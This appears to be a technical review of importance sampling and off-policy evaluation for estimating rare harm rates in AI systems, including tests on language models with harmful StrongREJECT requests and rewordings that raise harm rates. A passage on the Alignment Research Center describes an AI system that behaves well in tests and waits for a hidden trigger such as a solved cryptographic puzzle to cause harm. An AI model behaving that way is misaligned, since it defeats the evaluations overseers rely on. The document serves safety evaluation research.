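| Effective sample size, weighted scores | 250 | 1.1 |
| Largest share of the total, weighted scores | 0.4% | 95% |

The estimated standard error doesn't reveal the problem in 61% of evaluations because it comes from the same runs as the estimate. The 250 type A scores are all equal, so nearly all the variation comes from how many of them there are. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance can't be a reliable sign of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance, whatever the target and proposal are. That sample size can be as large as 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1,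 so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but they also show the problem in a simulation with up to a million draws.

Sanz-Alonso's paper contains an accidental example. It estimates χ² using 100 million draws from a standard normal proposal, for normal targets with increasingly distant means. For a target mean of 3.5, the estimate gives a minimum sample size of about 10,000. The exact formula for χ² between normal distributions, which Sanz-Alonso and Wang later published, gives about 170,000. Most of the average comes from draws above 6, and 100 million draws have only a 10% chance of including any.

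The effective sample size is

(Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one run has all the weight. For weights p/q, it is roughly n/(1 + χ²(p‖q)). In the example it is 250 whether or not type B appears, because the harmless runs have weights of about 2 and dominate both sums. This correctly describes how well the sample would estimate an ordinary bounded score, but it doesn't show how well the sample would estimate harm.

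Calculating the effective sample size from the weighted scores instead of the weights makes it specific to harm. It then falls to 1.1 once a type B run appears, but stays at 250 if none does. The corresponding true value, n/(1 + χ²(p*‖q)), is 0.6, which is impossible to get from a sample because the sample formula never gives less than 1. Elvira and Martino warn that a low effective sample size is a sign of trouble but a high one doesn't imply good results. Sanz-Alonso suggests a version based on the KL divergence for cases where the variance is infinite, but in this example it would also be 250.

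Chatterjee and Diaconis propose measuring the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples of the same size. They suggest accepting the sample size if the average share is below, say, 1%. With weighted scores, the average share in the example is about 33%, so the test correctly rejects the sample size. But a single evaluation without type B gives 0.4%, which would pass. Repeating the evaluation ten times takes 5,000 runs, which have a 99% chance of including type B anyway.

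The measure fails when the missing region is rare enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case in which one of N outcomes has about half the target's probability, but the proposal draws all N equally often. Until that outcome appears, all the weights are equal, so the largest share of the total weight is tiny.

Evaluators can also check whether the weights of all the runs average 1, as they should. In the example, the average has a standard error of 4.5%, so the check can detect when a tenth of ordinary runs are missing, but not when only 0.009% are.

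*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this failure for normal distributions with two harmful regions and a proposal centred on one of them. Although the estimator is unbiased, the estimate settles on the probability of the region the proposal covers, and the measured relative error looks small. A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), gives an efficiency guarantee for mixtures that include the most likely point of every harmful region, but the evaluator has to find all of them first.

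### Changing the weights

Several methods make the estimate more stable by changing the weights. They help when a few large weights dominate the sample, but they can't account for a type of harm that is missing from the sample.

**Self-normalised weights.** The evaluator divides the weighted sum of the scores by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ w h/Σ w.

Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so this works even if the evaluator knows p only up to a constant factor. However, it introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between −1 and 1, Sanz-Alonso and Wang bound both the bias and the mean squared error by 4(1 + χ²(p‖q))/n. In the two-type example, the bound is 0.016 after 500 runs, which is 160 times the harm rate.

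The sum of the weights adds its own noise. In the original example, where type A is the common one, this noise raises the relative standard error from about 14.6% to 16.5%. The effect is much worse with a very good proposal. If every run is harmful, the two sums are equal, so the estimated harm rate is 100%.

Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, point out that the self-normalised estimate from a single run is that run's score, so its expected value is the average under q. As n grows, the estimate's expected value moves towards the average under p, sometimes extremely slowly. If q describes a safe policy and p a dangerous one, the estimate can stay close to the safe policy's performance with a narrow confidence interval. They propose keeping only the runs in a region that contains all relevant outcomes and has a known probability under q, then multiplying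 their average by that probability. This estimate is unbiased provided at least one run falls in the region.

**Truncating weights** means replacing every weight above a cap M with M. This limits the variance, but it can only lower the expected estimate of harm. A common rule, due to Ionides, sets the cap at √n times the average weight. In the swapped example, when an evaluation has one type B run, applying this rule to the weighted scores reduces the estimate from 0.00019 to 0.000019. The estimate goes from almost twice the true rate to less than a fifth of it.

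**Power-mean weights.** Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (2025), pull each weight smoothly towards 1. The version they use in most of their experiments replaces w with

w/(1 − λ + λw),

which never exceeds 1/λ. Let I = 1 + χ²(p‖q). With λ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(In)) and enough samples, the estimate for a score between −1 and 1 exceeds the true average by more than

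(7/3)√(2I ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at most δ, and the same holds on the other side. The gain is in how the error depends on δ. With ordinary or self-normalised weights, it can grow as √(1/δ). For δ = 0.0001, 1/δ is 10,000, but ln(1/δ) is only 9.2.

Metelli and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For δ below 1/4, I of at least 3 and large enough n, there are distributions and a bounded score for which any estimator is wrong by at least √(I ln(1/δ)/(6n)) with probability at least δ. The proof uses an outcome that the proposal rarely draws and whose score may be positive or negative. If none of the n samples includes that outcome, the data are the same whether its score is positive or negative, so no estimator can be right in both cases.

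One test of the method estimated the average of a cosine under a normal distribution. After 1,000 samples, the mean error was 5.8 with ordinary weights, 5.1 with self-normalised weights, 4.2 with truncated weights and 2.1 with power-mean weights tuned from the data. This test favours the method because the true average is almost zero under both the target and the proposal, so pulling the weights towards 1 causes almost no bias. In the two-type example, where harmful runs have weights below 1, the correction with δ = 0.05 would raise the estimated harm rate by about 8% on average. The guaranteed limit on the error would be 0.36, because it has to hold for every bounded score.

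*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) corrects the largest weights by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The evaluator fits the distribution to the n/5 or 3√n largest weights, whichever is fewer (67 out of 500), then replaces these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution and caps any that exceed the largest original weight at that weight. This usually causes less bias than truncation because the large weights remain different from one another.

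The fit also estimates a shape parameter, k, which measures how heavy the tail is. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5. Vehtari and colleagues found that smoothed estimates were still useful up to a k of about 0.7 and unreliable above that. A high k is therefore a good warning that the proposal is too narrow. The cross-entropy method's badly fitted proposal, with a standard deviation of 0.22, has a k of 1 − 0.22² = 0.95. But k can't reveal the silent failure, because all the type A weights are equal and there is no tail to fit.

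*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (Tan, Walker and Everitt, 2026) found minimal benefit from smoothing when samples move from the proposal to the target through a series of intermediate distributions. Each step is small enough that the weights vary little even without smoothing.

### Limits on the true harm rate

The evaluator can put a lower limit on the harm rate c without assuming anything about the proposal. The estimate is never negative and its average is at most c, even if the proposal leaves out some harmful runs. By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds 20c at most 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that c is at least a twentieth of the estimate.

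Truncation gives a better lower limit because its downward bias is safe here. If the evaluator fixes a cap M on the weighted scores in advance, the true average of the capped scores is at most c, and Hoeffding's inequality applies because they lie between 0 and M. With a cap of 0.00002, a typical evaluation without type B gives a lower limit of 0.0000089, which is correct but far below the true harm rate of 0.0001.

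For an upper limit, the evaluator must know the largest value b that a weighted score can take, including scores for types of harm that have not appeared. Thomas and Brunskill apply Hoeffding's inequality to weighted samples of this kind. With confidence 1 − δ,

c ≤ ĉ + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

In the swapped example, b is 0.09, and the 95% upper limit after 500 runs without type B is 0.49%. This is hardly better than the 0.6% that the rule of three gives for 500 clean runs of direct sampling. The betting method does much better. When all the observed scores are far below b, its limit is approximately

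ĉ + 3b/n,

which is 0.055% here. The term 3b/n is the rule of three multiplied by the largest possible score, and it allows for harm that the runs have missed.

If the sample contains no type B, an evaluator who instead takes b from the data would use the largest score in the sample, 0.00002. Hoeffding's upper limit would then be about 0.000011, a ninth of the true rate.

The data can't justify a smaller b. In 61% of evaluations, the 500 runs would look the same whether the policy had no type B harm, as much as this one, or ten times as much. An upper limit that holds at least 95% of the time for all three policies must therefore be high enough for the worst of them when type B harm is absent from the runs. The evaluator can rule out the worst policy only by assuming something about what the proposal missed. Carey's grain of truth is one such assumption, and it sets b to ac.

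Drawing a tenth of the runs from the target distribution limits b to 10 without any assumption, so the limit 3b/n is 6% after 500 runs. But the rule of three gives the same limit for 50 clean runs of direct sampling, and 50 of the 500 runs came from the target, so the other 450 do not lower the limit.

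## Importance sampling tested on language models

Importance weights are easy to calculate for a language model, because the probability of an answer made up of the tokens x₁ to x_T is the product of the token probabilities,

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1)),

where every factor also depends on the request. If the proposal is another language model with the same vocabulary, q(x) is a product of the same form and the weight p(x)/q(x) is exact. The support condition holds too, because a language model gives every token some probability, unless the sampling software cuts off the least likely ones.

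Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on answers to a fixed request, and Wu and Hilton tested it on inputs that lead to a fixed output.

### Turning the model into its own proposal

A good proposal produces the same harmful answers as the target model, only more often, so Angell and colleagues build theirs by altering the target. They run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and take the difference between its average activations on the two sets. Shifting the activations in the direction of this difference while the model generates text makes harmful answers more common, and the researchers can choose the size of the shift.

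The shift also affects tokens that have nothing to do with harm, and these small differences multiply over a long answer. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful. Direct sampling then has an exp(KL), the rough number of runs needed, of 10,000. If the altered model makes the first ten tokens of a typical harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, exp(KL) falls to 5. But if it also makes each of the next 300 tokens 2% less likely than under the target model, those tokens together become about 430 times less likely, and exp(KL) rises to about 2,100.

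The researchers therefore switch to the target model after a certain number of tokens. From then on, each token has the same probability under the proposal as under the target, so the weight stops changing. Before the switch, they mix the two models' probabilities for each token. If the target makes up a share α of the mixture, no token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. With α = 0.5, the weight can still reach about a million after 20 tokens. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole answer, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixture, would limit the weight to 2 with the same α.

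They use the cross-entropy method to choose the size of the shift, the share α and the switching point. They generate answers under randomly chosen settings and select the combination of settings that gives the harmful answers the highest weighted total of log probabilities. They do this with a tenth of the requests, then use the same combination for all of them. If the total pools these requests, one with a harm rate of 0.1 counts 1,000 times as much as one with a harm rate of 0.0001. The chosen settings would then mostly suit requests with high harm rates, which need importance sampling least.

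### Harmful answers to 313 requests

The researchers put the same 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B and four other small open models. The requests had no wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. A fine-tuned judge model scored all the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
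|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request.

The researchers then estimated each request's harm rate from 1,000 answers by the altered model, and most estimates agreed with the rate among the 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, importance sampling matched the larger sample with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate harm rates of around 0.0001 from 500 answers. The saving in computation is smaller, because both models have to process each token written before the switch, and finding good settings takes additional answers.

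A smaller experiment measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in two of the models, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

### What the comparison can confirm

The harm rate measured from the 10,000 ordinary answers is itself noisy. If ten answers are harmful, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. If one is, the interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a factor of about 220. At a harm rate of 0.0001, the comparison can therefore show that the estimates are about right on average over many requests, but it can't confirm the estimate for any single request.

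Angell and colleagues left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. By the percentages above, that leaves about 85 requests for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B, the two safest models. The omission also distorts the comparison for the remaining requests. A request with a true harm rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. If it does, the reference value is at least ten times too high, and an accurate importance sampling estimate looks much too low.

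They also raised any estimate below one in a million to that value. Because they measure error by the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the reference, part of the measured advantage of importance sampling depends on this floor. For example, with 500 ordinary answers and a harm rate of one in 10,000, direct sampling has a 95% chance of finding no harm. Its estimate of zero then becomes one in a million, which is 100 times too low. With a floor of one in 100,000, it would have been only ten times too low.

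Some of the reported harm rates are too small to check. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about demeaning someone because of their gender is 5 × 10⁻¹², so an evaluator would have to sample about 200 billion ordinary answers to expect one harmful one. The estimate is also right only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 billion ordinary answers.

A value this small may also mean that the proposal has failed. This happens when the altered model writes harmful answers that the target would almost never write, while the target's harmful answers may start differently. For example, one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B begins by offering general information and warning that the activity is illegal. An altered model that complies at once would rarely write that opening. The estimate therefore puts no upper limit on Phi-4's true harm rate.

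For the same question, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero, most likely because the judge flagged none of the altered model's answers. A reworded version of the question has an estimated harm rate of 0.14.

Rewordings provide a better test of the high estimates. The researchers had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 requests and picked the version with the highest estimated harm rate. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 fresh answers from the unaltered model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the selected versions, compared with 11% of the originals. The figures were 31% and 5% for Phi-4, and 64% and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. This confirms that the method can find risky wordings, but it doesn't test the low estimates.

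All of these experiments used single answers from models that don't reason before answering. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to include the probability of both the reasoning and the answer, and in a conversation it would have to cover every turn. The paper gives formulas for both cases but leaves testing them to future work. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so switching back to the target model early would matter even more.

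### Searching for inputs that trigger a rare output

Wu and Hilton introduced the general problem, which they call low probability estimation. Given a model and a formally specified input distribution, the goal is to estimate the probability that the model's output has some property, even when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. In their experiments, the property is that the model's most likely next token is a particular target token.

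The tests used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, code and Spanish text. Each distribution draws the tokens at different positions independently. The reference values came from running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and the target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536, which gives direct sampling at best about an even chance of seeing the target token at least once. The reference values are noisy here too, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

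One of their importance samplers, independent token gradient importance sampling, changes the probabilities of the input tokens separately at each position.

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, starting with the target distribution.
2. For each input, use the gradient of the target token's score (the number from which the model calculates its probability) to estimate how much the score would change if a different token stood at each position.
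3. Average these estimates over the inputs, then multiply each token's original probability by exp(s/T) and rescale, where s is its average effect on the score and T is a setting called the temperature.
4. Repeat with the new proposal, and weight every input that produces the target token by p(x)/q(x).

With T = 1, a token that raises the score by 2 has its sampling probability multiplied by about 7.4 relative to a token with no effect. The weights are easy to calculate because the tokens remain independent. This independence also makes the method work poorly when the output depends on a combination of tokens, such as two words that have an effect only when they appear together.

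Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling can find such combinations because it scores the whole input. Its proposal distribution is proportional to p(x)exp(S(x)/T), where S(x) is the target token's score on input x. The evaluator can't sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through the possible inputs. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk follow the proposal distribution in the long run. The method discards the early part of the walk and weights the remaining inputs in proportion to exp(−S(x)/T). The constant in the weights is unknown and must also be estimated. Successive inputs differ by at most one token, so the walk provides less information than the same number of independent samples.

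### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton also tested quadratic logit decomposition, which can give a positive estimate without finding any input that produces the target token. The logits in its name are the model's scores for tokens.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations, from which it calculates the scores.
2. Choose a direction that matters for the target token. They use the direction of the shortest change in the activations that would make the model output that token, measured in units that allow for how much the activations normally vary.
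3. Split each recorded vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b, so that the two parts are uncorrelated across the sample.
4. Combine every a with every b, and count the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target token.

The slides for their conference talk, *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, give the same count as the final estimate.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target token only when a is unusually large and b is also unusual, and each happens independently in one of every 1,000 inputs. The true probability is one in a million, so 65,536 inputs have only a 6% chance of producing the token. But the same inputs contain about 66 suitable values of a and 66 of b. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 produce the token, so the estimate is correct at about one in a million.

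The gain disappears if one part accounts for almost all the rarity. If a has to take a value that occurs once in a million inputs and b can take any value, the sample probably contains no suitable a. The estimate can also be badly wrong if a and b are uncorrelated but not independent. If the two unusual values in the example always occurred together, the true probability would be one in 1,000, but the estimate would still be one in a million. More samples can't correct this error, and Wu and Hilton found that the method's accuracy levelled off as the sample grew.

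In Wu and Hilton's experiments, both importance samplers beat quadratic logit decomposition, which in turn beat a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The simpler method did little better than the best constant guess, which they used as a stand-in for direct sampling. Of the two samplers, the gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. They suggest that this is because larger models respond less linearly to individual tokens.

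This ranking depends partly on the error measure. If p is the true probability and r the estimate, the loss is p/r − ln(p/r) − 1. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to tokens with known probabilities. An evaluator who faces an unknown probability has no such tokens and would have to use the raw estimates, which would be less accurate.

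The setting is also simpler than real cases of harm. Developers could easily block a single dangerous token with a filter, and people don't choose the words of a request independently. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both limitations.

### When no example can be found

An importance sampling estimate is above zero only if at least one of the sampled runs is harmful, so the method can't succeed where a search for a harmful example fails. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a 256-bit string that looks random, and finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible. Importance sampling would therefore estimate the probability of that string as zero, while treating the output as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without a search.

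The same problem can arise with probabilities that matter, such as the probability of harm. Suppose a policy causes harm whenever the hash of a request begins with 40 zero bits, which happens about once in a trillion requests. A red team would need about a trillion tries to find such a request, and a near miss would not show it where to look next. Someone who understood the rule could calculate the expected harm rate without running the policy, though the requests the policy actually receives might include none with such a hash.

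The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where both authors worked, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without needing an example of one, because an AI system might deliberately behave well during tests and cause harm in real use. Its researchers argue that such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use. It would then have a tiny probability of causing a catastrophe in testing, but a much higher one than a system that didn't intend harm, so even a rough estimate could tell the two apart. This approach fails if the evaluator's input distribution leaves out the trigger for the harmful behavior. For example, the system might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day.

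The approach they described in 2024 models a network's activations one layer at a time. The evaluator chooses a family of distributions, such as multivariate normals, and starts from the input distribution. For each layer, the evaluator uses the previous layer's distribution to calculate the best approximation within that family, then estimates the probability of harm from the distribution at the output. If a catastrophe requires 20 independent features to be active at once, each with a probability of one in 100, the estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰.

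Such estimates depend on detecting when features aren't independent. The researchers gave the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results agree. The results always agree, but a layer-by-layer model that treats them as independent coin tosses estimates the probability of agreement at one half. The researchers considered the framework fundamentally flawed for this and other reasons, and reported that it had not yet beaten importance sampling.

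### Competing with direct sampling

In 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center adopted the more specific goal of matching the accuracy of direct sampling, with the same amount of computing, by analysing a network's structure. Their post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸, and the post says that estimating them separately takes roughly 3 million samples instead of 10¹⁸. A million samples per condition is too few for a reliable answer, because there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs and the estimate is zero. About 76 million per condition would reduce the relative standard error to 20%, and the total would still be far below 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability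 would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The post conjectures that a suitable explanation of a network's structure always exists and can be found in at most a constant multiple of the network's training time. This would make the approach practical for any system that developers have the resources to train.

The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm updates the cumulants of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. These cumulants include means, covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution.

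The test on rare events used a network with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, whose last activation function was replaced with a step that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. With about as much computing as 5,695 direct samples, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around 1.8 in a million. Direct sampling would need about 6 million samples, roughly 1,100 times as many, to match that accuracy. The algorithm remained better than every other method tested down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower.

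The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. When estimating average outputs, the most detailed versions of the algorithm did worse than direct sampling in networks with eight hidden layers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than direct sampling, even when they do fewer calculations, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

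Training creates a more basic difficulty. The algorithm ignores cumulants above a certain order because they are small in a random network, but training can make some of them important. The researchers suspect the algorithm would need extra advice about which ones to track, updated at every training step, and they don't yet have a way to produce it, even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, includes a 432-parameter model for which matching direct sampling would be a major breakthrough.

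In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but again for random networks. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, estimates about a 10% chance that the organisation will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include efficiently explaining trained models and answering questions about their behaviour that sampling cannot answer. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

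## Judging a new policy from another policy's recorded runs

Sometimes an evaluator can't run the new policy. A hospital can't try an untested dosing policy on patients just to evaluate it, but it has records of patients treated under its current policy. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how the new policy would perform. One approach is importance sampling, but the evaluator can't choose the proposal because it is the logging policy, which produced the records. Another is to learn a model of the rewards from the records, and some methods combine the two.

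### The weight of a recorded run

Suppose a run has T steps. At each step, the policy observes a situation s and picks an action a, and the environment then produces a reward and the next situation. Under the new policy π, the probability of a run is

P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T),

where P stands for the environment's probabilities (those of the rewards work the same way). Under the logging policy μ, the formula is the same with μ in place of π. Dividing the first by the second cancels every P and leaves the trajectory weight

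w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T).

The hospital can therefore weight its records without knowing how patients respond to treatment. To estimate the new policy's expected reward, it multiplies each recorded run's total reward by that run's w and averages the results. It estimates expected harm the same way, using each run's harm instead of its reward. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation for agents that see only part of their environment, where each action's probability depends on the whole history instead of the current situation.

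The environment's response probabilities cancel out of the importance weights only if the environment responds in the same way to both policies. The log must include everything that influenced the logging policy's choices. If it doesn't include the probability of each action taken, the evaluator has to estimate those probabilities. The logging policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

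### Why long runs are a problem

Suppose the logging policy chooses evenly between two actions at every step, and the new policy picks the first action 90% of the time. A step has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the first action was taken and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if the second was. The average squared ratio is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

The choices at different steps are independent, so the average squared weight of a run of T steps is 1.64 to the power of T. For 20 steps, this is about 20,000. Even if every run earns the same reward, estimating the new policy's expected reward with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 500,000 logged runs.

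Smaller logs usually give estimates that are far too low. A typical logged run takes each action ten times and has a weight of about 0.00004. The new policy takes the first action at least 18 times in about two thirds of its runs, but there is an 82% chance that a log of 1,000 runs contains no such run. In that case, the estimate leaves out most of the new policy's reward and harm.

The weights of language-model agents vary even more. Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks such as online shopping and household chores described in text. Even when they replaced half of the new agent's actions with random ones, a run's weight could differ from 1 by a factor of about 10¹⁵ (a log weight of magnitude 35).

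### Weighting each reward separately

An action can't affect rewards that the policy has already received. The evaluator can therefore weight the reward at step t by the ratios up to that step only:

ρ₁r₁ + ρ₁ρ₂r₂ + … + ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T r_T,

where ρₜ is the ratio for step t. This is still unbiased, because the later ratios average 1 whatever has happened before. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces these per-decision weights to work by Precup and colleagues in 2000, and uses the same idea for the tokens of a language model's answer during training.

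If each of the 20 steps in the example earns a reward of 1/20, per-decision weighting reduces the variance of a one-run estimate from about 20,000 to about 520. It requires a log that records when each reward arrived. If the only reward comes at the end, as when a patient survives or an agent completes a task, the per-decision weight is the same as the trajectory weight. Harm in the last few steps gets a weight almost as large as the trajectory weight.

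### Predicting the rewards instead

The evaluator can avoid weights by training a model r̂(s, a) on the log to predict the reward for each situation and action. For one-step runs, the estimate is the average over logged situations of

r̂(s, π) = Σ π(a|s) r̂(s, a),

where the sum is over all possible actions. This is known as the direct method. For longer runs, a method called fitted Q evaluation learns to predict the total future reward from each situation and action. Another option is to learn a simulator from the log and run the new policy in that.

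Model-based estimates usually vary much less than weighted ones, but they are biased if the model is wrong about the actions the new policy prefers. The logging policy may have rarely taken those actions, so the model may have the least data where accuracy matters most. A small variance is not evidence that the bias is small.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

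average of [r̂(s, π) + w(r − r̂(s, a))].

The doubly robust estimator has the same form as the estimator Zrnic and Candès use for selective labelling. It is correct on average if either the model or the weights are correct, as Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) prove in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*.

If the model is correct, r − r̂(s, a) averages to zero for every situation and action, so the correction is zero on average whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the average of w r̂(s, a) over the logging policy's actions equals r̂(s, π), so the two model terms cancel and leave the average of wr, the ordinary weighted estimate.

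For example, suppose a policy chooses once between two actions, where the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. The new policy picks the first action 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.76. A bad model predicts 0.6 for both actions. The weights are wrong if the evaluator believes that the logging policy picked the first action 75% of the time when the true rate was 50%.

| Average doubly robust estimate (true value 0.76) | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
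|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Wrong model | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With correct weights, a correct model also reduces the variance of a one-run estimate from 0.73 to 0.26. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the rewards, which the weights still multiply. This limits the method's value for rare harm. If every action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, even a perfect model leaves the variance almost unchanged, because it can't predict which runs will be harmful.

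For longer runs, the doubly robust estimator subtracts a correction from the per-decision estimate. Niekum's lecture slides, *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, give the correction at step t as

w₁…ₜ q̂(sₜ, aₜ) − w₁…ₜ₋₁ v̂(sₜ),

where w₁…ₜ is the product of the first t ratios, q̂ predicts future reward and v̂ is its average over the new policy's actions. This term averages zero but tends to rise and fall with the per-decision estimate, so subtracting it reduces the variance. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method and often got mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than earlier methods did. The products of ratios remain, however, so a poor model still leaves the length problem in place.

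### Weighting the situations a policy visits

Many different histories can lead to the same situation. If only the current situation affects what happens next, the evaluator can ignore how the run got there and weight each reward by

(probability that π visits s)/(probability that μ visits s) × π(a|s)/μ(a|s).

The environment's probabilities don't cancel in the first ratio, so the evaluator has to estimate it from the log. One way is to work forward from the first step, where every situation has a weight of 1. At each later step, a situation's weight is an average over the logged runs that reach it. Each run contributes the weight of its previous situation times the ratio for the action it took there.

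If the actions in the 20-step example don't affect which situations come next, every situation has a weight of 1 and no reward has a weight above 1.8.

| Weights used, with a reward of 1/20 at each step | Variance from one run | Runs for 20% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 19,800 | 500,000 |
| Per-decision | 520 | 13,000 |
| Visited situations, known exactly | 0.032 | 1 |

This is the best case. If the record leaves out something that affects the future, such as a patient's earlier doses, the method averages over histories that should have different weights, and the estimate is biased. If the situation includes the whole transcript so far, as it does for a language-model agent, only one history leads to each situation, so the weight is again the full product of ratios.

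Leaving out the first ratio also causes bias. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, omits it to keep the variance low. The method corrects the probability of each token, but the histories still come from the old policy. The resulting error grows with the total difference between the two policies over the whole run.

### A guaranteed minimum before deployment

A company deciding whether to replace a policy may care more about how bad the new policy could be than about the best estimate of its reward. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) calculate a lower limit on the new policy's expected reward. They scale each run's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the trajectory weight, cap the result, and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the capped values. The limit remains valid because capping,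 like actions missing from the log, can only lower the average. They choose the cap using a twentieth of the runs and calculate the limit from the rest, so that the cap is fixed in advance.

They first tested this on mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, with runs of 20 steps. Across 100,000 logged runs, the weighted rewards averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a 95% lower limit of about −5.8 million. The empirical Bernstein limit was about −130,000 without capping. Capping raised it to 0.154, and the best cap was around 100.

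The second test used a simulator built from a large company's website data. The policy chose between two types of advertisement over 20 steps and earned a reward of 1 for each click. The logging policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per run and the new one averaged 0.086. After 2 million logged runs, the lower limit on the new policy's average was 0.077, just enough to show that it was better. After 5 million, the limit was 0.0803. If clicks are roughly independent, running the new policy about 6,000 times would usually have been enough to show the improvement. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting millions of runs was practical, but few hospitals could collect that many.

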